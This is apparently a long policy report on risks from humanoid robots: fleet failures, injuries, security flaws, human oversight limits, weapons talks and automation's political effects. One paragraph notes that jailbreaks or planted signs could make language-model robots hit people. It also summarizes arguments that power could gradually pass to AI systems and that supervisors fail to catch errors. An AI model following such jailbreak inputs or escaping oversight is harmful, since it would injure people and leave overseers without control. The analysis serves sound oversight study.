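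On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st item of data where it had only 20, and the computers crashed. A bug in an automatic check had let the update through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

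No regulator could have stopped the CrowdStrike update within 78 minutes. Protection against such a failure has to be in place before release, so the speed of an agency's emergency orders matters less here than it did for the 737 MAX. A similar fault in a humanoid could be worse in one respect, because a walking robot may fall when its computer crashes. But airlines and hospitals needed the computers running CrowdStrike's software every minute, and hardly anyone depends on a humanoid in that way yet.

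The closest case with moving robots happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when many of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 数智研究社 (2026), gives a figure of about 80 to 100 taxis, and the private AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu* gives 100 or more. Police reported no injuries, though several cars hit stopped taxis from behind. One passenger waited almost two hours on an elevated road until traffic police arrived.

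According to 数智研究社, the taxis had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a safety routine that made them stop where they were. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed in outlying districts. If that explanation is right, each car did roughly what its designers intended. Stopping is sensible for one car in trouble, but a hundred cars stopping together blocked main roads, a problem that a safety test on a single car would not have shown.

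Authorities reacted fairly quickly once the failure was visible. China suspended permits for driverless taxis for several months, San Vicente reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). By mid-June, drafters had finished a mandatory standard that would require a car to cope by itself when its connection fails, according to 数智研究社.

Conditions outside the machines can also make many of them fail at once. During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026, some idling Waymo taxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, as Trock (2026) describes in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Similar cars met the same conditions together, so they failed without a bad update or an attack. A power cut or a failed wireless network could affect the humanoids in a warehouse in the same way.

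### What has gone wrong with humanoids

The injuries by humanoid robots on public record each involve a single robot, often one performing for an audience. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an investigation by the magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes three cases in China. The OECD's incident monitor lists two more, *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) and *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

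| Date | What happened | Reported harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang | Four lost teeth, three stitches | 中国新闻周刊 |
| December 2025 | A robot copying human movements kicked an engineer | Pain | OECD |
| February 2026 | A robot left its planned path in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator | Bruising | 中国新闻周刊 |
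| March 2026 | A dancing robot hit a child in the face in a Shaanxi shopping mall | Unspecified injury | OECD |
| June 2026 | A robot doing martial arts kicked a boy in the stomach in Urumqi | Pain | 中国新闻周刊 |

Nothing suggests that one software fault caused these injuries. The museum in Xiangyang said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. No barrier separated the robot from the public in Xiangyang, Chengdu or Urumqi. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business, and that operators don't know what counts as compliance because there is no common standard. Barriers would probably have prevented all three injuries, whatever made the robots move.

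The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) reports that several humanoids also failed around two robotics events in Beijing in August 2026. Some lost control or hit barriers, one broke at the waist, and another thrashed. These look like different faults in prototypes under strain rather than one fault spreading.

Security research gives better evidence that a fault could spread. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take control of the research version of Unitree's G1 from nearby. Unitree's cloud service did not check who owned a robot, so anyone with a valid account could get secret information about someone else's, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme says that a compromised robot could attack the next one in range, but he tested this with only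 two robots in one room. Unitree had fixed the cloud service in July. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a software update in September blocked the rest of the attack, though Laflamme has not verified this.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European cybersecurity law, describes another weakness of the G1. The whole fleet shares the same security keys, so anyone who extracts them from one robot has them for all. Such a weakness has also been found in household robots. A researcher who bought two Shark robot vacuums found that credentials from one could control the other, and then saw about 674,000 vacuums on the network whose responses suggested that they accepted such commands. Modern Robotics reports that the company fixed the problem in July 2026 and that there is no public evidence that criminals used it. No one seems to have reported a real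 attack on a fleet of humanoids either.

Known flaws in robots often go unfixed. In December 2026, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database with 255 records of weaknesses in robots. Only about half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software, according to Modern Robotics. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety, but this is not a count of attacks.

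### Who would notice?

A bad update could be less obvious than CrowdStrike's. Suppose it makes 1 robot in 1,000 lurch at somebody each month, and the 100,000 robots are spread over 2,000 sites with 50 robots each. The fleet would have 100 lurches a month, but staff at an average site would see one every 20 months and might well dismiss it as an oddity. Only somebody who combined reports from many sites would see the pattern. The maker could do this from the robots' logs, but it has a commercial reason to keep bad news quiet.

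Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A 2025 revision gives them five days to report the most serious crashes. The report form includes a field for the software version, so the agency can look for a fault common to many cars, although companies often keep the version out of the published data. The requirements for humanoids are more scattered.

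| Machine and place | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car on a US road | Manufacturer or operator, to NHTSA | Crashes above set thresholds of harm or damage |
| Humanoid in a US workplace | Employer, to OSHA | A worker's death within 8 hours; a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye within 24 hours |
| Humanoid in a US home | Manufacturer, importer or seller, to the CPSC | A defect that could create a substantial danger |
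| Humanoid in an EU home | Manufacturer, to national authorities | Accidents that cause death or serious harm; security flaws that attackers are exploiting |

The European duty to report security flaws, which took effect on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closest to an early warning for whole fleets. It would not normally cover a maker's own faulty update unless the update affected security. Employers would report to OSHA separately, and OSHA's rules do not require them to state the robot's software version.

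Even the reporting rules for cars don't cover near misses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 taxis because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The Austin school district had counted at least 19 such violations using cameras on its buses. None had led to a crash, so crash reports would not have revealed the problem. Few homes or warehouses have an independent camera that would record similar faults in a humanoid robot.

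Incident registers fill part of the gap, but mostly by collecting news stories. The Xiangyang injury, in which a child lost four teeth, happened on 12 November 2025, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应*, a report by the newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026). It attracted wide attention only in late August 2026, and the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) is dated 29 August. During this observational lag of nine months, the museum formally opened its humanoid exhibit, and a maker on a monthly schedule could have sent nine updates.

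The registers can also count one event twice. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) and *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), dated three days apart, probably describe the same thrashing robot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, on the Urumqi kick, relies on five press reports, identifies the robot only as a likely Unitree G1 and says the exact cause was not established. Another register, The Machine Record, normally requires two independent news sources but accepts a single document from a regulator or court, as it did for *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry on a 2019 accident with an industrial robot. None of these entries gives the hours similar robots had worked without harm, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them.

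Academic research has the same gaps. Most of the 121 studies in Sárosi's review concern physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer deal with cybersecurity or social questions. *SoK* (2026), a review of security and privacy in robots that run on large AI models, finds comparatively little evidence about the wider ecosystem around the robots or its governance. Li and colleagues discuss cascading failures, but mainly errors that pass from one part of a robot's AI system to another. Nobody seems to have published a study of how faults occur together across a working humanoid fleet, and most of the logs it would need belong to the makers and their customers.

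## What does meaningful human control require, and how could it be lost?

The argument's fourth premise also implies that people will lose meaningful human control of humanoid robots. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, used it in an April 2013 paper on UK government policy, arguing that people should have meaningful control over every individual attack. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons.

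The word "meaningful" excludes the case of a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt without understanding the situation. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36 that such a person does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. They left much else open, which probably helped the phrase spread, since governments could endorse it while disagreeing about what it required. US policy instead used the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

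### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. For example, an ordinary shoplifter would have walked away on seeing a police officer at the door, whereas someone with an overwhelming compulsion might not have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to decisions made partly through machines and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

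The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by asking what the system would do if those reasons changed. People have good reason to want a robot carrying a box to keep walking, but if somebody collapses in the aisle, they have good reason to want it to stop or go around. If the robot would do so, it tracks that reason.

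The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect others. That person must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires anybody to steer or watch the machine at the moment it acts. A robot could therefore be under meaningful human control while working alone, and having somebody at the controls does not guarantee such control. The account is less clear about whose reasons count when people disagree. A warehouse manager may want boxes moved quickly, while workers want to cross the aisle safely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so the manager's wish for speed does not automatically take priority, but somebody still has to decide how slowly the robot should go. They also set no threshold for how reliably a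 system must respond to such reasons.

### Three robots

Some humanoids can be steered remotely by a person. 1X, for example, has planned for its staff to guide its NEO home robot through chores it has not yet learned. Such a robot can track reasons that no current model handles well, because the operator understands that a crying child matters more than the dishes. But it tracks them only as fast as the operator can see and respond. If the video and commands together take half a second and the operator needs one second to react, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 2.4 metres before the robot responds. Tracing is fairly easy for the operator's choices but harder for a fall, because software on the robot controls its balance.

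The second humanoid is one of twenty in a warehouse, each acting alone under one supervisor. The robot's software does most of the tracking, and the supervisor handles whatever the robots flag. The supervisor may know the building well but understand little about the AI model. The person who best satisfies the tracing condition could be an engineer at the manufacturer who tested the latest update and approved its release, if the company has given someone that job.

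The third is the household robot in Illinois, which has no supervisor. The family gives it instructions, but it also has to respond to reasons nobody mentions, such as the grandfather changing his mind about being lifted. The family cannot be expected to understand the model, so tracing has to lead to the maker. If the maker goes bankrupt, as Aldebaran did, there may be nobody left who both understands the robot and is responsible for it.

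A robot can also respond to the wrong person's reasons. Perlo and colleagues point out that robots controlled by language models inherit those models' weakness to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safety rules. An attacker might use a jailbreak to make a robot hit somebody. They add that a picture or sign in front of the robot's cameras could have the same effect. The owner might not notice until the robot moved.

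### Why a supervisor may not be in control

Research on human attention gives reason to doubt that the warehouse supervisor in particular would notice problems reliably. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer for two hours and reported whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Supervising reliable robots is a similar task, with long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

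Even an alert person takes time to step in. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control from an automated car (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). The median was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6 seconds if the driver had been reading, and the slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds. The drivers faced no emergency, and people might react faster in one. But someone walking towards a robot covers almost 10 metres in 6 seconds, so a supervisor would be too slow to prevent most collisions.

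People also trust machines too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them were correct.

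The effect seems smaller among professionals. In a 2012 review that pooled studies of clinicians, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Training and experience probably help, though the tasks differed too much to compare directly.

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and it performed badly on the way for half of them (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. The sample was small and the robot was not a humanoid, but the result suggests that seeing a robot fail once does not make people wary of it.

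A supervisor of twenty robots also has to divide attention among them. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a simple formula. Let *N* be how long a robot can work safely without attention and *I* how long the supervisor needs to help it. While one robot works alone, the supervisor can help *N*/*I* others, so the maximum is

*N*/*I* + 1 robots.

If each intervention takes 30 seconds, a supervisor of twenty robots needs each one to work alone for at least 19 × 30 = 570 seconds, or nine and a half minutes, between interventions. That leaves no time for rest. In a 2007 study of people redirecting simulated missiles, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found that performance declined once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. With that limit, the supervisor can help each robot only about once every 14 minutes.

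Even then, each robot needs help 3.5% of the time. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of the other nineteen needs help at any given moment is 1 − 0.965^19, or about 49%. A faulty update could make all twenty fail at once, and the last robot would wait nine and a half minutes for help.

These numbers are similar to those for driverless cars. In 2023 Cruise said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. An assistant responsible for 20 cars would therefore be busy for 40% to 80% of a shift.

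A robot can also request help only with problems it detects. If it makes an undetected error, the supervisor has to be looking at the right screen to catch it. A supervisor who divides their time equally among twenty robots has a 5% chance of watching the right one at any moment.

Supervisors are still good at handling slower problems, such as a robot that keeps returning to a blocked aisle, and they can take a robot out of service. Preventing a collision within a second or two has to be left to the robot and its maker.

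### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the person nominally in charge, who may have had little control over what happened. She compares that person to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash, except that it protects the driver, while the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

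One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on them. Elish argues that years of reliable automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

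A later accident is an even better example. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

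Investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. But Uber had relied on one person to stay attentive through long, uneventful drives, even though psychologists had known since Mackworth that people do this badly. In experiments that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020, people also blamed the driver more than the automated car when both made mistakes.

Courts don't always follow this pattern. The Florida jury, for example, assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal crash. No supervisor of a humanoid is known to have been blamed for the robot's behaviour, but the lawsuit over the Starship delivery robot names its human monitor as well as the company.

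A moral crumple zone can look like tracing because in both cases a particular person answers for what the machine did, but tracing also requires that the person understood the machine and could influence it. A company that appoints a supervisor for twenty robots has somebody to blame, but it may still fail to meet the tracing condition. The condition could also fail if no one is to blame, which is the responsibility gap that concerns lawyers and philosophers.

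### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to override it or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The "safe state" wording suits a walking robot better than rules that require an emergency stop to end with the power off.

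Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these provisions meet much of the tracing condition, and the power to override helps meet the tracking condition.

The law's weakness is that it depends on people being able to provide the oversight it requires. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2022) and found that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He also argues that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting responsibility from its maker to the person overseeing it. Awareness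 of automation bias alone is unlikely to cure it. For Article 14 to work, makers would need to show through testing that supervisors catch errors in practice.

Article 14 also may not apply to many humanoids, because it covers only high-risk systems, and a robot that just carries boxes may well not count as one.

The Machinery Regulation is more specific. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, the supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of its operation, receive warnings of dangerous situations, and be able to stop it remotely. The machine must not be able to run if this supervisory function is switched off. These requirements would help the supervisor in the warehouse, but the Regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

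### Losing control by small steps

Where rules don't specify how much control people must have over robots, makers and buyers decide. They choose how many robots one person supervises, how much training that person gets, and how quickly someone must answer a call for help. If a supervisor costs €40,000 a year, supervision costs €8,000 per robot with five robots, €2,000 with twenty and €800 with fifty. A firm therefore saves money each time it gives a supervisor more robots, and if nothing goes wrong with twenty, fifty looks safe. The firm can lose control this way without anyone deciding to give it up, and may discover the loss only when an accident happens.

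A government can prevent this. In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines requiring at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. No equivalent seems to exist for humanoids. The ratio may be too strict or too lenient, but it is a public decision that officials can revise as evidence comes in.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden jump in what AI can do, and without the deliberate misuse or sudden machine takeover that discussions of AI risk usually imagine.

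Their argument starts with why the economy, culture and governments serve people reasonably well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these systems have always needed people to function. A firm needs workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Human needs counted without anyone having to plan for it, because the economy could not run without human labour.

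If AI can do the work more cheaply, this second kind of influence weakens. Firms that keep strict human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that the systems affect each other, so companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and public opinion, weakening any attempt to stop them. People might remain comfortable for a long time while their share of economic decisions shrank. In the extreme case, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food. The researchers conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

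One objection to this conclusion is that if AI systems really did what their owners wanted, the owners could use them to spot the danger and protect their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition still pushes each owner to delegate more, whatever the owners would prefer collectively. That reply is plausible for firms in a highly competitive market but less convincing for governments, which can restrict everyone at once, as with the supervision of driverless taxis.

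Another objection is that humans will keep control of the machines because someone will own them. If a few people or companies end up with most of the power, that is a serious problem, but humans would still be in control. That distinction might not matter much to a worker with no savings. The paper accepts that much of the debate concerns such concentration, but argues that power could also pass to the AI systems themselves.

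Governments that live on oil revenue offer a comparison for the claim about states, because they also depend less on taxing their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy across 113 countries. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This evidence gives the theory only weak support, and suggests that institutions built beforehand can make a large difference.

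The theory also depends on a forecast, mainly about mental work, that AI will not move people into new kinds of work as earlier automation did. Humanoids matter to the theory because they could extend AI's competition with human workers to physical work, but few of them do real work so far. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum" with few of the costs that the law attaches to human workers. They are right that robots pay no income tax, but product law, machinery law and liability already apply to them. Gradual loss of control is easy to imagine in a single warehouse and could be measured there, but for society as a whole it remains a theory about the future.

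### What governments have agreed

Thirteen years after the phrase entered the debate, there is still no treaty on human control of weapons. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so each has a veto. They agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

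Most governments had wanted more. JURIST cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in which 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on the final night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

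The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the other countries that resisted binding rules, according to Politico reporting cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome (ICRC, 2026).

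Such weapons are already subject to the laws of war, which apply to every weapon, so NPR's conclusion that they will remain unregulated for at least two years is too strong. A Red Cross lawyer quoted in the same report says that commanders remain accountable for using force lawfully. But the laws lack a rule on how much control a person must have.

The United States and China have made a less formal commitment. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its own account, China said more generally that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military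 agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement as covering major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. In the same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

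On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The first of four aims in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. This is close to tracking, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Britain's AI Security Institute considers today's safety techniques seriously limited, and warns that nobody can yet show they would hold up as AI becomes more capable (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). If the EU diplomats are right about Geneva, Britain had resisted binding rules on human control of weapons nine days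 before Burnham's call.

| Rule or statement | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | All weapons | Binding, with no specific rule on human control |
| UN expert mandate (JURIST) | Autonomous weapons | Talks until 2028, legal form undecided |
| US–China understanding (Lawder and Chiacu) | Military decisions that use AI | Spoken, not binding |
| "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office) | Advanced AI in general | Proposal for 2027 |
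| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk civilian systems | Adopted, duties not yet in force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervision of autonomous mobile machines | Adopted, applies from January 2027 |

For a humanoid in a warehouse or a home, only the two European laws are likely to matter soon. The AI Act does not apply to military systems.

Few military trials of humanoids have been reported. Time reported in 2026 that the American start-up Foundation had sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine, at first to help with reconnaissance near the front. Little is public about what they did there, and no humanoid appears to have used a weapon in combat. Drones are the more urgent problem. NPR cites a UN finding that they caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and adds that humans still control such weapons, though very remotely. Having a person at the controls did not protect those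 civilians. Nor is it enough for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who require a system to respond to moral reasons and not just to its operator's commands.

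## Could slow institutions turn robot adoption into political instability?

The last harm in the argument's fourth premise is political instability. It supposedly develops in five steps: robots take over tasks, some workers and regions lose pay or jobs, help reaches them late or never (Liu's distributive lag), they lose trust in government, and political positions harden. Some evidence supports each step, but nearly all of it concerns industrial robots or older machines, and no study seems to have followed the same people through all five.

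Political instability is better understood as widespread violence, or the fall of a government or constitution in a way its own rules don't allow. A strike or a swing towards a radical party is not instability in itself, since democracies exist partly to let people express such discontent. Most of the research measures votes, so it provides only indirect evidence about instability.

### Robots, jobs and wages

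*Robots and Jobs*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, provides the best-known estimates of job losses from robots. It compares US commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work. Zones counted as more exposed if they already had more of the industries where robots were spreading fastest, such as car manufacturing. After 1990, the most exposed zones lost jobs and wages relative to others. The zones had followed similar trends before then, so earlier decline probably doesn't explain the result.

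In the working paper, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. The estimates in the version published in 2020 were 0.2 points and 0.42%. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of the working paper, gives a local loss of 5.6 jobs per robot. That figure matches the top of the working paper's employment range, while the published estimate implies a loss of a little over three jobs per robot.

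The number of industrial robots in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, to about one per thousand workers, according to MIT Sloan. The national effect on employment was small. The published estimate is that this growth lowered the share of people in work by about 0.15 percentage points, though car-making regions bore much more of the loss than others.

Results from other countries are less gloomy. *Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China* cites research by Dauth and colleagues in Germany, where new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots eliminated. The Chinese study associates a 10% rise in robot density with 1.1% more high-skilled jobs, but also with fewer jobs in farming and mining. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* finds that manufacturing workers' own ratings of their health worsened where robots spread. The decline was almost as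 large among workers outside manufacturing, so competition with robots may not be the main reason.

The German result is reassuring about industrial robots but less so about humanoids. The service sector could absorb former factory workers because industrial robots can't stack shelves or help someone out of bed. Humanoid makers hope to sell machines that can, and if they succeed, displaced workers will have fewer jobs to move into.

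Very few humanoid robots are in use so far. If the roughly 10,000 doing real-world work each did half as much as a person on a single shift, together they would replace about 5,000 workers worldwide.

### Changes that job statistics miss

Early losses could be larger than official statistics show. In the warehouse that Liu describes, mobile robots take over the carrying but job titles stay the same, so the change doesn't appear in them.

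If 100 warehouse workers each spend 30% of their time moving goods and robots take over that task, 70 workers can do the rest. If 30 workers leave in a normal year, the firm can reach 70 by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. If orders grow by 43% instead, the firm keeps all 100 workers, but without robots it would have needed 143. In the second case, employment, job titles and unemployment claims all stay the same, and the 43 people the firm would have hired don't know that they missed out on a job.

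Something similar has happened with earlier automation. *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024) reviews a British study in which routine jobs declined mainly because employers hired fewer workers. Almost two thirds of the routine workers in the sample stayed in routine work, and only 3.4% became unemployed.

Liu expects such changes to appear first in wages, hours and workers' control over how fast they work. A labour ministry could monitor these, but it would need to know which warehouses had robots. The affected workers may not connect their situation with robots. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that many people blame other causes, such as immigration.

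### From losing out to voting

The most detailed European evidence on voting comes from Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), who studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. For each voter, they estimated which jobs someone with the same characteristics would probably have held before robots spread. Using current jobs would have been misleading, because a machine operator who lost a factory job to a robot might now be driving a van.

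Suppose one person would have had a 40% chance of assembly work and a 60% chance of shop work, and the two jobs score 0.8 and 0.3 for how easily machines can do them. The person's vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Someone with a 10% chance of assembly work and a 90% chance of shop work scores 0.35. Each person's exposure is their vulnerability multiplied by the pace of robot adoption in the country that year.

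People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary by Bocconi University. This is a large difference, because average support in the sample was only about 5%. The result held after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. Still, the great majority of highly exposed people did not vote for the radical right. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that automation was one of many causes and that the decline of trade unions might help explain why the reaction favoured the right.

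The best evidence on trust comes from an earlier working paper by the same researchers. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. This fits the fourth step, though it doesn't show that late or missing support caused the dissatisfaction.

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 American election was higher in local labour markets with greater exposure to robots, after allowing for trade and offshoring. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure there had been 10% lower. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reports that if the number of robots had barely grown before the election, she would also have won Pennsylvania and Wisconsin,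 and so the presidency, by 278 electoral votes to 260.

The claim that robots decided the election is weaker than it sounds. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost anything that shifted a few votes could have decided the result. The study also compares places, not individual voters, so it doesn't show that the people who lost out to robots were the ones who voted for Trump. Frey and colleagues themselves advised caution.

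Fear of losing a job may matter more for political stability than actually losing one. Jacobs and colleagues describe research on Germany, Switzerland and Britain in which people who kept routine jobs while other such jobs disappeared were more likely to vote for the populist right. Those who had lost or left routine jobs leaned left and were between 6% and 15% more likely to abstain. Abstention is also politically damaging, though it falls far short of revolt.

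Recent evidence from parliaments partly contradicts the last step. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a language model to classify what politicians said about AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Radical-right parties mostly supported rapid adoption, like the mainstream right, which would be surprising if they were mobilising workers against automation. The radical left was the clearest advocate of restrictions. AI and work accounted for less than 1% of speeches even in 2026.

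Their figures are more worrying for the third step. Of the responses to AI that politicians mentioned, 55.2% concerned investment and adoption, 21.8% regulation, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation for people who lose out. Parliaments might debate compensation more once losses are visible, but that would be late by Liu's standard. Elections may not bring compensation sooner. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why workers exposed to automation support right-wing populists, who often don't favour wider welfare payments. Distributive lag could last a long time if the parties that gain from it have no interest in shortening it.

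### When machines did cause riots

The best evidence that labour-saving machines can cause violence comes from the Swing riots of 1830. English farm labourers used to earn up to half their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain loose with a hand-held flail. A horse-powered threshing machine multiplied a worker's output by about five, and a water-powered one by about ten. The riots, carried out in the name of a mythical "Captain Swing", began in Kent in August and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest.

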